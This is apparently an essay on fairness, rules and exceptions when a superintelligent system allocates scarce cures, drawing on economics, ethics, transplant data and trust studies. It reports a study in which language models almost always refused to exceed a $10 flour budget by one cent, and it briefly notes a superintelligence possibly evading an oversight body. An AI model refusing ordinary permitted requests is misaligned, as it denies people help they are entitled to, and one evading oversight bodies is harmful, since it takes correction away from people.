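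*A Theory of Rule Development* (Ellison and Holden, 2013) presents an economic model of a similar problem. A manager knows what to do in every situation but cannot describe them all to her employee. She can only point to a case that has already arisen and tell him to treat sufficiently similar cases the same way. If she will never get another chance to make a rule, she should usually widen it until the last cases she adds come out wrong as often as right. If she will get more chances, she has a reason to start with a narrow rule, which leaves her more freedom in making later ones. How well her rules work in the long run can also depend on which cases happen to come up first.

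That last result is a reason not to build rules out of petitions, because the rule may depend on who asks first. If the girl's father does, the system may write a rule about death that leaves out the blind boy, but if the boy's parents do, it may write one about permanent harm that covers both children. The system could avoid this by considering everyone in the queue before it wrote any rule. Like the manager, it would still find it hard to put everything it knew into a rule that others could follow.

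People also disagree about which differences matter. Bunnik (2023), in *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, finds no principle that everyone accepts. "First come, first served" tends to favour assertive and well-informed patients, who get onto lists sooner. "Sickest first" can use up organs on people who will gain little from them, though this would matter less if the system's cures always worked. In surveys, the public consistently says that patients who caused their own illness should have less claim to an organ. Bunnik rejects this, partly because addiction is an illness and largely beyond people's control. So two people could both want an exception open to everyone in the girl's position and still disagree about whether a dying smoker is in that position.

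### Rules and judgment in today's AI

Designers of existing AI systems face a more modest version of this problem. In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2023), Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan discuss programs that use data to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. They argue that even a very accurate rule will be wrong for some people, so a decision-maker should take care to rule out the possibility that a person is an exception before applying the rule to them. The decision-maker should consider how far the rule takes account of the individual and how uncertain its prediction is, and take more care when a mistake would do more harm.

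They have a right to have someone check their case, but not a right to win. This right would help the girl, because the harm she faces is as great as it could be and a superintelligence could easily check. It would help the child at place 52,000 equally, because the duty to check applies whether or not anyone asks.

Current AI models have had trouble noticing when a rule no longer makes sense. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), by Matthew DiSorbo, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral, compared the choices of people and language models. In one scenario, a shopper is told to spend no more than $10 on flour for a friend's birthday cake, and the flour costs $10.01. Of the people asked, 92% would buy it, while the models almost always refused. Prompting the models with ethical theories did not fix this, and having them reason step by step helped only a little. Training them on people's decisions worked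 much better, even for new kinds of scenario, but only when the training included people's explanations.

It makes sense that explanations would help, because a reason, unlike a bare verdict, can carry over to a case that nobody has described. But the flour is an easy test, since spending an extra cent takes nothing from another customer. The experiment tests whether a model can recognize a rule's purpose, but not whether it can be fair to people with competing needs. The models also date from early 2025 and are now far behind newer ones.

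Developers have since written more about judgment. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules, but it keeps a few firm rules where mistakes could be catastrophic. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, moved in a similar direction in October 2026. It says that models should be faithful to what people intend, within firm limits set by OpenAI. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of that intent, and models should use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

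Anthropic's constitution also recommends an exercise that resembles the fourth position, in which Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and asks which response would be best across the whole group. Claude might refuse a dangerous request even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and grant a harmless one even if most senders had bad intentions. If the system applied this exercise to the father's petition, it would imagine every parent of a dying child and choose one answer for them all.

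The superintelligence would have a different reason for doing this exercise. Claude usually cannot tell which of those people it is talking to, so it has to give them all the same answer. The superintelligence in the example knows who the father is and how ill his daughter is, so it could give each parent a different answer. Fairness to the other parents should stop it from doing so. The exercise would also have to include people who would never think of asking, since they are not among those who might send a message.

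### When needs are equal and cures are too few

Treating the dying first works only while there are enough cures for all of them. If 1,200 patients a day would die without a cure and the system could treat 1,000, it would have to choose among people with the same reason to go first. The philosopher John Broome developed a theory for such cases in *Fairness* (1990). He defined a claim as a duty owed to the person herself, as distinct from other reasons for giving her something, and argued that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

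Fairness requires treating equal claims equally. If there is one spare cure for two children, perfect fairness would mean giving it to neither, but Broome did not recommend that. *Treating Broome Fairly*, by Piller, explains that Broome considered satisfying claims a separate moral requirement, which can conflict with fairness. Saving one child matters more than perfect fairness, and drawing lots preserves some fairness by giving both children the same chance. With 1,000 cures for 1,200 patients, a lottery would give each patient a five in six chance.

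Some philosophers find it odd that fairness alone would be satisfied if nobody got anything. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give the example of Romeo, who owes $20 to Abram and $60 to Benvolio but has only $40. He could pay them $10 and $30, half of what he owes each. By Broome's formula, it would be just as fair to pay them $5 and $15 and keep the rest. Wintein and Heilmann argue that fairness also requires meeting such debts as fully as possible, and that this requirement takes priority over proportionality when the two conflict. On their account, a system that owed both children a cure and let the last cure go to waste would be unfair to them as well as wasteful.

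Unequal claims are harder to settle fairly. Broome suggested a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better chances. Brad Hooker objected with the case of two people who need the same medicine, one to save her life and the other to save his little finger. If a life is a thousand times as important, a weighted lottery would give the man about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, and Hooker could not see why anyone should take even that risk. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not require a lottery when claims are so unequal, because it would be too unfair if the man won. A lottery makes more sense when claims are nearly equal. It would be strange to give one child no chance because doctors expected her to live 68 more years and the other child 69.

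Broome listed needs, rights and debts of gratitude among the possible sources of claims. The father's plea creates none of these. It shows how much he loves his daughter, but the other child's parents presumably love their child as much, so it gives the system no reason to weight the lottery in her favor.

The people who lose still deserve an explanation. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that an adequate one requires both that they had an equal chance beforehand and that the result could easily have gone the other way. This could be a problem for a superintelligence, which might be able to predict a coin toss or the output of an ordinary random-number program. If it knew who would win before it chose the method, it would really have picked the winner. To avoid this, it could let the parents draw the lots, using a method that it could neither predict nor influence.

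### Whether the numbers should count

The case for treating the dying first relied on comparing 3,000 deaths with 72. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek denied that such comparisons settle what to do. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs the whole dose or five people who need a fifth each. He thought it permissible to save the one. Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, reconstructs two of his arguments.

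One of Taurek's arguments starts from the common view that someone could give the drug to a friend who needed all of it, even if it could save five others. Taurek inferred that nobody has a duty to save the five, since friendship with the sixth person would not cancel such a duty. His other argument was that the losses do not add up from any point of view, because each of the six would lose only his own life and nobody would suffer five deaths. It makes sense to save as many equally valuable paintings as possible from a burning museum, but Taurek thought that people should not be treated like paintings. He suggested, with some hesitation, that he would toss a coin to decide whom to save.

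The argument from friendship comes closest in this debate to defending favours. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examined a related argument of Taurek's about choosing between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. Taurek held that the second stranger could permissibly save his own arm, and that an outsider's duty must be the same as his. Parfit asked whether some difference between them could explain why only the outsider has to save the life. An obvious difference is that the arm belongs to the stranger. In the same way, the girl's father may put her ahead of a thousand other children, but the system has no child of its own in the queue and is distributing cures on behalf of all the patients.

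In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome agreed with Taurek that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one. Unlike Taurek, he argued that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness.

Taurek himself accepted that a policy of saving the larger group can be justified. Suppose that people on a volcanic island buy a boat together and agree that its captain will rescue the larger group in an eruption. If 80 of them are at one end of the island and 20 at the other when the volcano erupts, someone who could not have known where they would be had an 80% chance of being rescued under this policy. Tossing a coin to choose which group to rescue would have given them a 50% chance. Everybody therefore had a reason to accept the policy in advance, and Taurek thought their agreement gave the captain a reason to follow it.

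The queue is much more like the boat than the drug, because the patients share the cures and can agree on a rule. Even someone who shares Taurek's doubts about adding up lives can therefore accept the rule for the dying, provided people actually agree to it. If they haven't, the system can claim only that they would have agreed if asked in time. Someone who already knows he has a slow disease might honestly reply that he would not agree now. The system would do better to ask people while they are still healthy.

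### An equal allowance of requests

Another way to treat people equally would be to give everyone the same number of requests. Suppose each patient had one pass to the front of the queue and could not sell it or give it away. Nobody would gain by begging, and the system would not have to decide whose reason was better. Passes would also cover reasons that no sensible rule would list. A bedridden woman at place 30,000 could use hers to be well for her son's wedding next week.

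Passes become less useful as more people use them. If all 40,000 patients used theirs today, the order would not change. Suppose the 4,000 dying patients use their passes, along with 4,000 others who would like to be cured sooner, and the system treats these patients in order of their places. It finishes treating them in eight days and everyone lives. If 8,000 others use their passes, it needs twelve days, and about 667 of the dying are still waiting when their ten days run out.

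Equal passes are also a poor match for unequal needs. Someone with an inherited disorder may face three fatal illnesses in a lifetime, while others face none. By Broome's standard, giving them one pass each would be unfair because their claims are not equal. A patient might also use his pass to attend a wedding at 30 and be dying at 50. Letting him die would be a terrible penalty for that choice, but saving him anyway would make the limit of one pass nearly meaningless. Babies would need guardians to use their passes for them, and some guardians would choose badly.

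These objections mostly don't apply if passes are for what people want and a rule covers what they need to survive. The system could set aside 50 of each day's 1,000 cures for people with passes and give the rest to the dying, then to everyone else in order. It would cure all 4,000 dying patients within five days, and the woman would have a reasonable chance of getting to the wedding.

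## How the prospect of favours changes what people do

In the calculations so far, patients behave the same way whatever the system does. But other parents would hear that a father had begged and his daughter had gone first. Some would beg too, and a few might do more than beg. Whether the favour is worth granting depends partly on how much they would change their behaviour and how much harm that would do.

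It would not take much to cancel the good of one favour. With a 0.1% risk of death for each extra day's wait, curing the girl today saves an expected 0.961 lives. Suppose the system then gives in to 25 other petitioners from her part of the queue, who are persuasive but in no danger. Each of their cures makes 39 people wait another day, so the expected number of deaths is

25 × 39 × 0.001 = 0.975.

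A superintelligence ought to be able to turn those 25 people away. Economists have tried to explain why human authorities find this so hard, and only some of their reasons apply to a superintelligence.

### The cost of being open to persuasion

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the problem inside companies, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). They use the term influence costs for what an organisation loses when people try to sway its decisions for their own benefit, and when it tries to limit those attempts. Employees polish their credentials when they could be working. Managers make bad decisions because people who want something from them distort what they report. Limiting influence also does harm, since a manager who stops listening to her staff will miss things she needs to know.

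Milgrom and Roberts argue that influence costs arise even when a manager is honest and intelligent. She could avoid them by ignoring all attempts at persuasion, but she will not always want to. Suppose she promises to promote whoever produces the most, to get everyone to work hard. When the job falls vacant, someone other than the top producer is better qualified for it, and she would now do better to break her promise. Her staff can see this coming, so they work on their qualifications instead. She would have been better off giving up the choice in advance.

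Some firms do give up such choices. Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, builds on Milgrom and Roberts's 1988 argument that rigid practices can be worth having even when they look inefficient. Promotion by seniority sometimes puts a weaker candidate in the job, but it gives employees little reason to flatter the boss. A first-come queue has the same advantage.

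A rigid rule does the least harm when a decision matters enormously to the people competing over it but hardly affects the total good done. If there is one spare cure for the girl and the child at place 52,000, both families will do almost anything to get it, but one child will live whichever family succeeds, so drawing lots saves as many lives as choosing between them. Deciding whether dying patients should go ahead of everyone else is different, because about 3,000 lives depend on it. A rule too rigid to let them through would do far more harm than any lobbying.

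The power to intervene can do harm even when its holder has promised not to use it. When the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals in 1980, it resolved to let Houston run independently. Houston paid its key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive soon said that Tenneco had to apply "the same standard of compensation to everyone". Within a year, Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers and a quarter of the staff who explored for oil. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees elsewhere in Tenneco may have envied the bonuses and made the exception hard to sustain. They also think executives may simply have seen a chance to cut wages, so the case is only suggestive.

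### Ten petitioners and one benefit

Economists often model lobbying as a contest in which effort buys a better chance of winning. Suppose ten petitioners compete for a benefit worth 100 to each of them, and each one's chance of success is their share of the total effort. Someone who spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* can expect to gain

100 × *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

This is highest when one more unit of effort would add exactly one unit to their expected winnings:

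100 × *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² = 1.

If all ten petitioners spend the same amount, *Y* is 9*x* and the equation becomes 900*x* / 100*x*² = 1. Each petitioner therefore spends 9 for a one in ten chance of winning 100, which is worth 10. Together, the ten spend 90.

| Number of petitioners | Effort by each | Total effort | Expected gain for each, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
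| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

If one of the ten petitioners stopped trying while the other nine carried on, that petitioner would get nothing. But if all ten stopped and the system drew lots, each would still have a one in ten chance and would save the 9 they would otherwise spend on trying.

The total effort in this model is always less than the benefit, so competing for a spare cure still leaves the petitioners as a group better off than if nobody received it, though only slightly when there are many of them. If the system instead takes a cure from one patient and gives it to another whose need is no greater, there is no net benefit to offset the 90. People may also compete harder than the model predicts. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that participants in laboratory contests commonly put in significantly more effort than the theory predicts.

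The model may overstate the waste in other ways, since a father who begs for an afternoon gives up little. It also assumes that effort improves a petitioner's chances. If the system ignored effort, and petitioners knew this, they would do best to make none.

### Help that the helper would rather not withhold

The prospect of help can also lead people to do less for themselves. The economist James Buchanan analysed this in 1975 as the Samaritan's dilemma. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, presents Buchanan's version as a game between a helper and a recipient. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the helper's ranking listed first.

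| | Recipient makes an effort | Recipient makes little effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper helps** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Helper refuses** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The helper prefers to help whatever the recipient does, because helping gets her 4 rather than 2 if he makes an effort and 3 rather than 1 if he makes little. The recipient can therefore count on help, and with help coming, he prefers to make little effort. The helper ends up with 3 when she could have had 4.

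She would not improve matters by refusing everyone. The recipient would make an effort, but each of them would get only 2. She does best if she can make her help conditional on his effort, because he then gets 3 for trying and 1 for not trying. But if he makes no effort anyway, she will still prefer to help him.

FEE, a free-market think tank, recounts a classroom example of Buchanan's that is close to the father's petition. A teacher who raises one student's grade because the student complained has taken the easy way out, and more students will soon complain. Buchanan thought that helpers needed what an article in ProMarket calls strategic courage, the willingness to accept a loss now for a better result later. They could also rely on rules. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* examines an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s, as evidence of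 how private organisations can adopt rules that reduce the problem.

The girl could not have done anything to avoid needing help. But a man at place 40,000 with a slow disease might be able to stay alive until day 40 by taking tablets that make him feel sick. If he knows the system will move him up as soon as his life is in danger, he may stop taking them.

Help does not always have this effect. Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. In his example, a farmer who works four hours a day may cut back to two if someone gives his household more food than it lacks. But if he has spare land and someone gives him a tractor and some training, he may work eight hours. A cure can be more like the tractor, because it lets people do things for themselves that they were too ill to do.

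Another objection is that a kind enough helper has no dilemma. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* shows that when the helper is sufficiently altruistic, neither player could do better without the other doing worse. According to *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, the dilemma arises only if an altruistic helper also dislikes helping someone who does not return her goodwill. A superintelligence might feel no such resentment towards the man with the tablets. But the patients he overtook would still wait longer, and the two-player game does not include them.

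Economists also have a theory, which Gary Becker called the rotten kid theorem, in which generosity makes selfish people behave better. Suppose a parent always shares the family's income equally with a selfish child, after seeing what the child has done. If the child gained 10 by doing something that cost the parent 30, the family would lose 20 overall and the child's half would shrink by 10, so the child chooses not to do it.

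Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, works out when each theory applies. A helper who acts last can get the result she wants only if recipients cannot change how much they gain from what she gives up. Becker's child cannot change this, because a pound is worth a pound to everyone in the family. A recipient who can make himself needier can change it, and he gets more help by doing so. The man with the tablets can do this by no longer taking them. An early cure would only spare him some discomfort while he takes them, but it would save his life once he stops.

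### Why a good authority might bind itself

Governments can have the same difficulty. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule, even if everyone agrees on what it should aim for and it knows exactly what its policies will do.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never pay for flood defences, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are there, dams and levees are worth the money. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees. Governments face a similar temptation with patents. Once someone has invented a product, it would be most efficient to let everybody copy it, but a government that always did so would discourage inventors.

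The same reasoning explains how a well-meaning government can produce needless inflation. In the model, unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected. The government is therefore tempted to allow slightly more inflation than people expect, but people learn to expect it. Prices then rise faster, and unemployment is no lower than with stable prices.

In Kydland and Prescott's model, the problem arises because the government ignores that people made their earlier decisions by predicting what it would do now. They point out that the government is not short-sighted, since it considers the whole future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on citizens having conflicting interests.

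In Montagnes and Wolton's *Rule versus Discretion* (2017), a firm deciding whether to enter a new market must predict how it will be regulated before anyone knows how much harm its product will do. A regulator who is free to decide later will impose strict requirements if the harm is serious. If the harm is slight, he can impose none, but he cannot compensate the firm for the risk it took. The firm may therefore stay out even though the regulator has no bias against it, and a moderate rule fixed in advance can do more good than discretion. Discretion can still be better if the firm is sure it will be regulated and unsure only how strictly.

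An authority bound by rules can still grant some requests. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set different responses to different circumstances, provided it does so beforehand. "Whoever would die before their turn goes first" is such a rule. These arguments therefore count against deciding each petition on its merits as it arrives, but they are compatible with an exception open to everyone in the same position.

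### What a superintelligence could ignore

According to Milgrom and Roberts, people in authority cannot escape influence, partly because they depend on others for information. Knowing that people exaggerate does not help much. Suppose every parent describes their child as two points sicker than the truth on a ten-point scale, and a doctor who knows this subtracts two. His decisions will be right, but an honest parent's child will look two points healthier than she is. So all the parents go on exaggerating, although none gains by it.

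In Powell's model, the effort that people put into this is proportional to the weight the decision-maker gives to evidence they can manipulate. If *k* is the precision of what the decision-maker already knows and *e* is the precision of the evidence, that weight is

*e* / (*k* + *e*).

If the decision-maker's own knowledge is as precise as people's accounts, the accounts get a weight of one half. If it is 99 times as precise, they get a weight of one hundredth, and people put in one fiftieth as much effort as in the first case. A superintelligence that already knew how ill every child was would give the parents' accounts practically no weight, so the parents would have hardly any reason to exaggerate.

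The system could also ignore pleading, but patients would have to believe that it did. Those who were unsure might keep flattering it, as Pettit would expect of people who depend on a master's goodwill. If the system happened to move the girl up under a new rule a week after her father begged, many people would conclude that begging had worked, unless they knew that the child at place 52,000 had moved up too.

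The man who stops taking his tablets is harder to deal with because he is not deceiving anyone. By the time the system considers his case, he really will die before his turn. The father could do something similar by refusing to eat until the system cured his daughter. If he meant it, two lives would depend on the system's answer.

A rule that puts the dying first would still work well if many people behaved this way. In the earlier example, 4,000 of the first 40,000 patients had ten days to live, and treating them first cut the number of deaths from 3,000 to 72. Suppose some of the other 36,000 patients make themselves equally ill. The system can cure 10,000 people in ten days, so up to 6,000 of them, or one in six, could do this and everyone with ten days to live would still be cured in time. If all 6,000 came from the back of the queue, where people have most to gain, the extra waiting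 would cause about 250 deaths, still far fewer than 3,000. Few people would risk their lives to be well a few weeks sooner.

Exceptions that people can easily qualify for are much more vulnerable to gaming. If the system gave priority to anyone too ill to work, thousands of patients could stop working tomorrow, and it would be hard to tell which of them had needed to.

The system might try to prevent this by announcing that anyone who makes himself ill on purpose will keep his original place. But when the man with the tablets is dying, and 39 people could save him by waiting one more day, a benevolent system will want to break its own rule, and he may have counted on that. If it did, it would be making the best decision available at the time, like the government that builds levees, but it would also encourage others to do what he did.

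A superintelligence has an advantage over that government because it might be its own future policymaker, and so could choose a policy once and keep to it. The government's problem, according to Kydland and Prescott, was that nothing would make future policymakers consider how people had relied on predictions of their decisions. If the system could foresee that the father would starve himself only if he expected to succeed, it could deter him with a settled policy of ignoring such threats. But he would have to believe the policy, and the more obviously the system cares about people, the harder it is to believe that it will let one of them die.

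Buchanan's other remedy was to give the decision to an agent with fixed instructions. This would fail if the system could overrule the agent, because petitioners would appeal to the system instead. An independent body that could block any cure outside the published rules would be more convincing, if people could build one that a superintelligence couldn't evade.

The system could also make such tactics less rewarding without letting anyone die. It could cure the man on the last safe day instead of at once, or use ordinary medicine to keep him alive until day 40. He would then gain little or nothing by stopping his tablets, whether or not he believed the system's threats.

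### Exceptions in American heart transplants

Evidence from the American system for allocating donor hearts suggests that exceptions can become common when they are easy to obtain. In October 2018 the system began to rank adult patients in six levels of urgency. One aim of adding levels was to reduce the number of patients who needed an exception to the standard criteria. Instead, the proportion of listings with exceptions rose to about 30–40%, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025).

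A hospital that wants an exception argues that its patient is as ill as patients at a higher status. The patient moves up immediately, and a regional board of transplant specialists reviews the request afterwards. From October 2018 to the end of 2023, hospitals submitted 21,596 applications on behalf of 8,269 adults, and the boards approved 96.9% of them. The median application took three days to reach a board, and 2,087 of the patients, about a quarter, had received a heart before the board received the application.

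The boards later turned down the applications of 115 of these patients. Ahn and colleagues estimate that, without the exceptions, 7,381 other candidates would have ranked above them for the hearts they received. Within six weeks, 117 of those candidates had died or become too ill to stay on the list, while 2,326 had received a different heart. The exceptions cannot have caused all 117 deaths and removals, since 115 hearts could have helped at most 115 people, and some of those people would have survived without them.

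Some of the 115 had moved up a long way. Of the 67 who received a heart at status 2, 19 would otherwise have been at status 6, the lowest. These estimates assume that hospitals would have done nothing differently if they had known at once that a board would refuse. They might instead have run new tests and qualified their patients in the ordinary way.

Patients with exceptions were also generally less urgent cases than those who met the standard criteria, and less likely to die while waiting, which is a serious problem for a system meant to put the sickest first. The situation resembles that of the 25 persuasive petitioners, except that here doctors did the persuading on their patients' behalf.

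These records don't show why the doctors asked. Some may have wanted an advantage for their own patients, and others may have believed, perhaps rightly, that the six statuses overlooked something important. The 96.9% approval rate could mean that the boards were lenient or that hospitals mostly made good requests. The share of a hospital's patients with exception requests ranged from none to all, which suggests that local habits mattered, though differences between hospitals' patients could also explain some of the variation. The whole ranking also changed in 2018, so we can't be sure that easy approval caused the rise in exceptions.

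The standard criteria also have a weakness, because a patient's status can depend on which treatment the doctors choose. A doctor who puts a patient on a mechanical pump may move them up the list without asking for an exception. Even a board that caught every false claim would find nothing wrong, since the patient really is on the pump and may well need it.

The liver system reviews exception requests before they take effect. In May 2019 it gave this work to a single national board with published guidance. Ahn and colleagues report that decisions became faster and approvals less common, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients. This suggests that the board could refuse more requests without endangering people, although central review and clearer guidance may have mattered as much as the timing. Ahn and colleagues recommend that the heart system also review requests first. Only 1.1%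 of the adults with heart exceptions died or became too ill for a transplant before their applications arrived, which lessens the usual worry that patients will die during the review. A superintelligence could avoid even that delay by checking each request as soon as someone made it.

Exceptions can be common even when experts review each request. Since 2021, a national board of specialists has reviewed exception requests for children who need heart transplants. Harris, Bearl and Wright (2025), in *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board*, examined 591 requests and found that the board approved 91% of them, although only 55% followed its written guidance. For the most urgent status, the board approved 97% of the requests that followed the guidance and 62% of those that did not. For the next status down, it approved 98% and 95%, so following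 the guidance made little difference there.

Harris and colleagues suggest that when the board almost always approves a certain kind of request, the standard rules should cover such cases. One of their examples is a 5 kg baby whose heart muscle is failing and who depends on drugs to keep their heart pumping. Under their proposal, such a baby would get priority without anyone having to ask, and hospitals would request exceptions only in unusual cases.

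## What visible favours do to public trust

According to the argument from consent, patients who learn of the girl's cure will stop believing that the system applies the same rules to everyone. Nobody can yet test this on a superintelligence, but researchers have studied how people react when a doctor lets someone jump a queue or a government excuses an adviser who broke its rules.

The favour saves at most one life, so its benefit would be cancelled if news of it led one other patient to stay away from a cure that would have saved him. A survey could not detect a change of one person in a queue of 40,000. But a patient who is furious with the system may still turn up on the right day, because nobody else can cure him. The harm therefore depends largely on whether people who lose trust also stay away from treatment, and most studies measure only the attitudes people report.

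### Impartial officials and trusting citizens

The political scientist Bo Rothstein has long argued that impartial officials make people more trusting, even of strangers. Rothstein and Teorell (2008), in *What Is Quality of Government?*, say that officials are impartial if they consider nothing about a person or case that the law or policy does not specify beforehand. This forbids bribery, favouritism, nepotism and discrimination, while allowing laws that help particular groups. For example, a state may pay an allowance to poor families with children, but an official may not withhold it because of a family's ethnicity.

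By this standard, the rule "Whoever would die before their turn goes first" is impartial, but moving the girl up because her father begged is not. The standard is also stricter than the fourth position, because it would forbid an exception on grounds that no published rule mentioned, even if the grounds were excellent and the system made the same exception for the child at place 52,000.

Officials' behaviour might affect trust between strangers because people draw conclusions from it about everyone else. Someone who sees a clerk take bribes may infer that other people get ahead through bribery. Povitkina, Martinangeli and Jagers (2026) describe a general belief that people stop trusting one another when political institutions work badly.

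International comparisons fit the theory. *Political Corruption and Social Trust* (Eek and Rothstein, 2005) cites a correlation of 0.75 between how much a country's people trust one another and how free of corruption the country is. In *The Impact of Quality of Government as Impartiality*, Teorell asked experts on public administration to rate the institutions of 52 countries, and concluded that impartiality increases trust in institutions. But countries with impartial officials tend to differ from others in many ways, including wealth, and people who trust one another may find it easier to build honest institutions. An experiment can separate these possibilities by changing only what the official does.

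### Watching someone go first

Eek and Rothstein's experiment closely resembles the father's petition. They asked 64 Swedish students to imagine falling ill in a foreign city and going to see a doctor. In the lift they meet a man who also feels very ill. Several people are already in the waiting room. The man asks for help, and the doctor tells him to wait in line, but he keeps appealing.

Each student read eight endings. In some, the man whispers that he feels very ill, or the doctor takes him aside and asks how ill he is. In others, one of them proposes a bribe of 500 kronor, then about $66. The man either sees the doctor at once or has to wait. Half the students read about a police station instead, where the man was in a hurry to report a car break-in. After each ending, the students rated their trust in the doctor or police officer from 1 to 7. These were the average ratings for the doctor:

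| What happens | Man goes first | Man waits |
|---|---|---|
| He pleads | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| The doctor asks how ill he is | 5.38 | 4.49 |
| He offers a bribe | 2.41 | 5.71 |
| The doctor asks for a bribe | 2.06 | 2.40 |

Giving in to a plea instead of refusing it lowered trust in the doctor by 0.28 points and in the police officer by 0.46. Accepting the man's bribe instead of refusing it lowered trust by about three points in both settings, roughly eight times as much. When Eek and Rothstein combined all the endings without a bribe, trust was slightly higher if the man went first (4.70) than if he waited (4.45), but the difference was not statistically significant. Their overall finding that queue-jumping reduces trust therefore comes from the endings with bribes.

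Among the endings without bribes, the students trusted the doctor most when he asked about the man's illness and then helped him. They trusted him 0.89 points less if he asked, heard that the man was very ill and left him in the queue. They also trusted the police officer 0.83 points less if he asked how rushed the man was and then left him waiting. But of the endings without bribes, they trusted the officer most when he refused a plea. Both sets of ratings suggest that knowing about someone's need and doing nothing can reduce trust too. The doctor's ratings are also encouraging for a system that looks for urgent cases itself.

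The students had also imagined that they were ill and waiting, so the man was going ahead of them, and the doctor never asked how they felt. The doctor's help was close to a favour, yet it did little harm to the students' trust, and even less to their trust in other people. Without a bribe, they rated people in the city at 4.49 if the man went first and 4.48 if he waited. With a bribe, the ratings were 4.17 if it succeeded and 4.55 if it failed.

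A later article of the same name (Rothstein and Eek, 2009) reported the Swedish results alongside those of 82 Romanian students. The Romanians trusted other people less to begin with, but bribes and successful queue-jumping affected trust in both countries.

The participants were small groups of students reacting to a story, and since they read every ending, they could probably guess what the researchers were interested in. The experiment also did not measure how long the effects last. Eek and Rothstein chose an unknown country because they doubted one incident would change anyone's mind at home, where people already have a view of how far they can trust others. If they were right, a favour would do more harm in the system's first week than after it had run the queue properly for ten years.

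### Benefits that depend on someone's judgement

A single incident may matter less than a standing practice. In *Making and Breaking Social Capital*, Kumlin and Rothstein (2005) used Swedish survey data to study the effects of such a practice. Some welfare benefits are universal and go to everyone who meets a simple condition. For others, officials examine each applicant's needs, which leaves more room for suspicion about the officials and other applicants. Kumlin and Rothstein found that people who had dealt with universal programmes tended to trust others more, while people who had repeatedly dealt with needs-tested ones tended to trust others less.

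People usually apply for needs-tested help when something has gone wrong in their lives, which may itself make them less trusting. Bergh, Jordahl and Öhrvall (2019), in *Does welfare state universality promote social trust?*, note that a Danish study reduced this problem by following the same people over time and also found that needs-tested programmes lowered trust.

Their own results suggest otherwise. They surveyed Swedes who had moved to 13 countries. On a scale from 0 to 10, those in countries with universal welfare systems rated their trust in other people at 7.7 on average, compared with 7.4 and 7.2 in two groups of countries with less universal systems. If the welfare systems had caused the gap, it should have been wider among people who had lived in their new country longer, but it was not. It almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for income inequality. Only 27% of the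 expatriates they contacted answered the survey, and some may rarely have visited a welfare office, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Needs-testing differs from favouritism because officials are supposed to judge every applicant by the same criteria. If it still reduces trust, that would count against the fourth position as well as against favours. Under a rule that puts the dying first, patients might start to wonder whether the people ahead of them were really dying, a doubt that a first-come queue would not raise.

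### Fair treatment and obedience

The American psychologist Tom Tyler approached trust by asking why people obey the law. He argues that they care about how an authority makes decisions as well as what it decides. They look for what psychologists call procedural justice, which means seeing that the authority applies its rules without bias, listens to them, explains its decisions and treats them with respect. Tyler and two colleagues (2015) reported in a review that perceived legitimacy influences obedience and cooperation at least as much as fear of punishment does.

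The favour to the girl would fail Tyler's test because the system would be biased towards her. But a refusal could also fail it, if the system neither listened to her father nor gave him reasons.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) combined 123 studies with 200,966 participants and found a significant correlation between seeing the police as fair and seeing them as legitimate. This does not show that fair treatment causes people to see the police as legitimate, because people who already support the police may be readier to call them fair. The review also found that social identity explained part of this link. People who feel fairly treated are more likely to identify with the police or the community they represent, and those who do are more likely to think the police legitimate. A superintelligence might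 benefit less from this, since many people would find it hard to identify with a machine.

Most patients would only hear about the girl's cure, so experiments on onlookers are especially relevant. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, about 300 people saw the police treat someone else either fairly or unfairly. Their trust in the police averaged 3.70 after fair treatment and 3.01 after unfair, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. The gap in perceived legitimacy was about 0.5 standard deviations.

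That effect is substantial, but it comes from comparing good treatment with bad. Nivette, Nägel and Stan (2024) recommend in *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice* that researchers also include ordinary treatment, rather than comparing only extremes. The patients who heard about the girl would have seen the system do something kind for somebody else, but they would not have seen it insult or threaten anyone.

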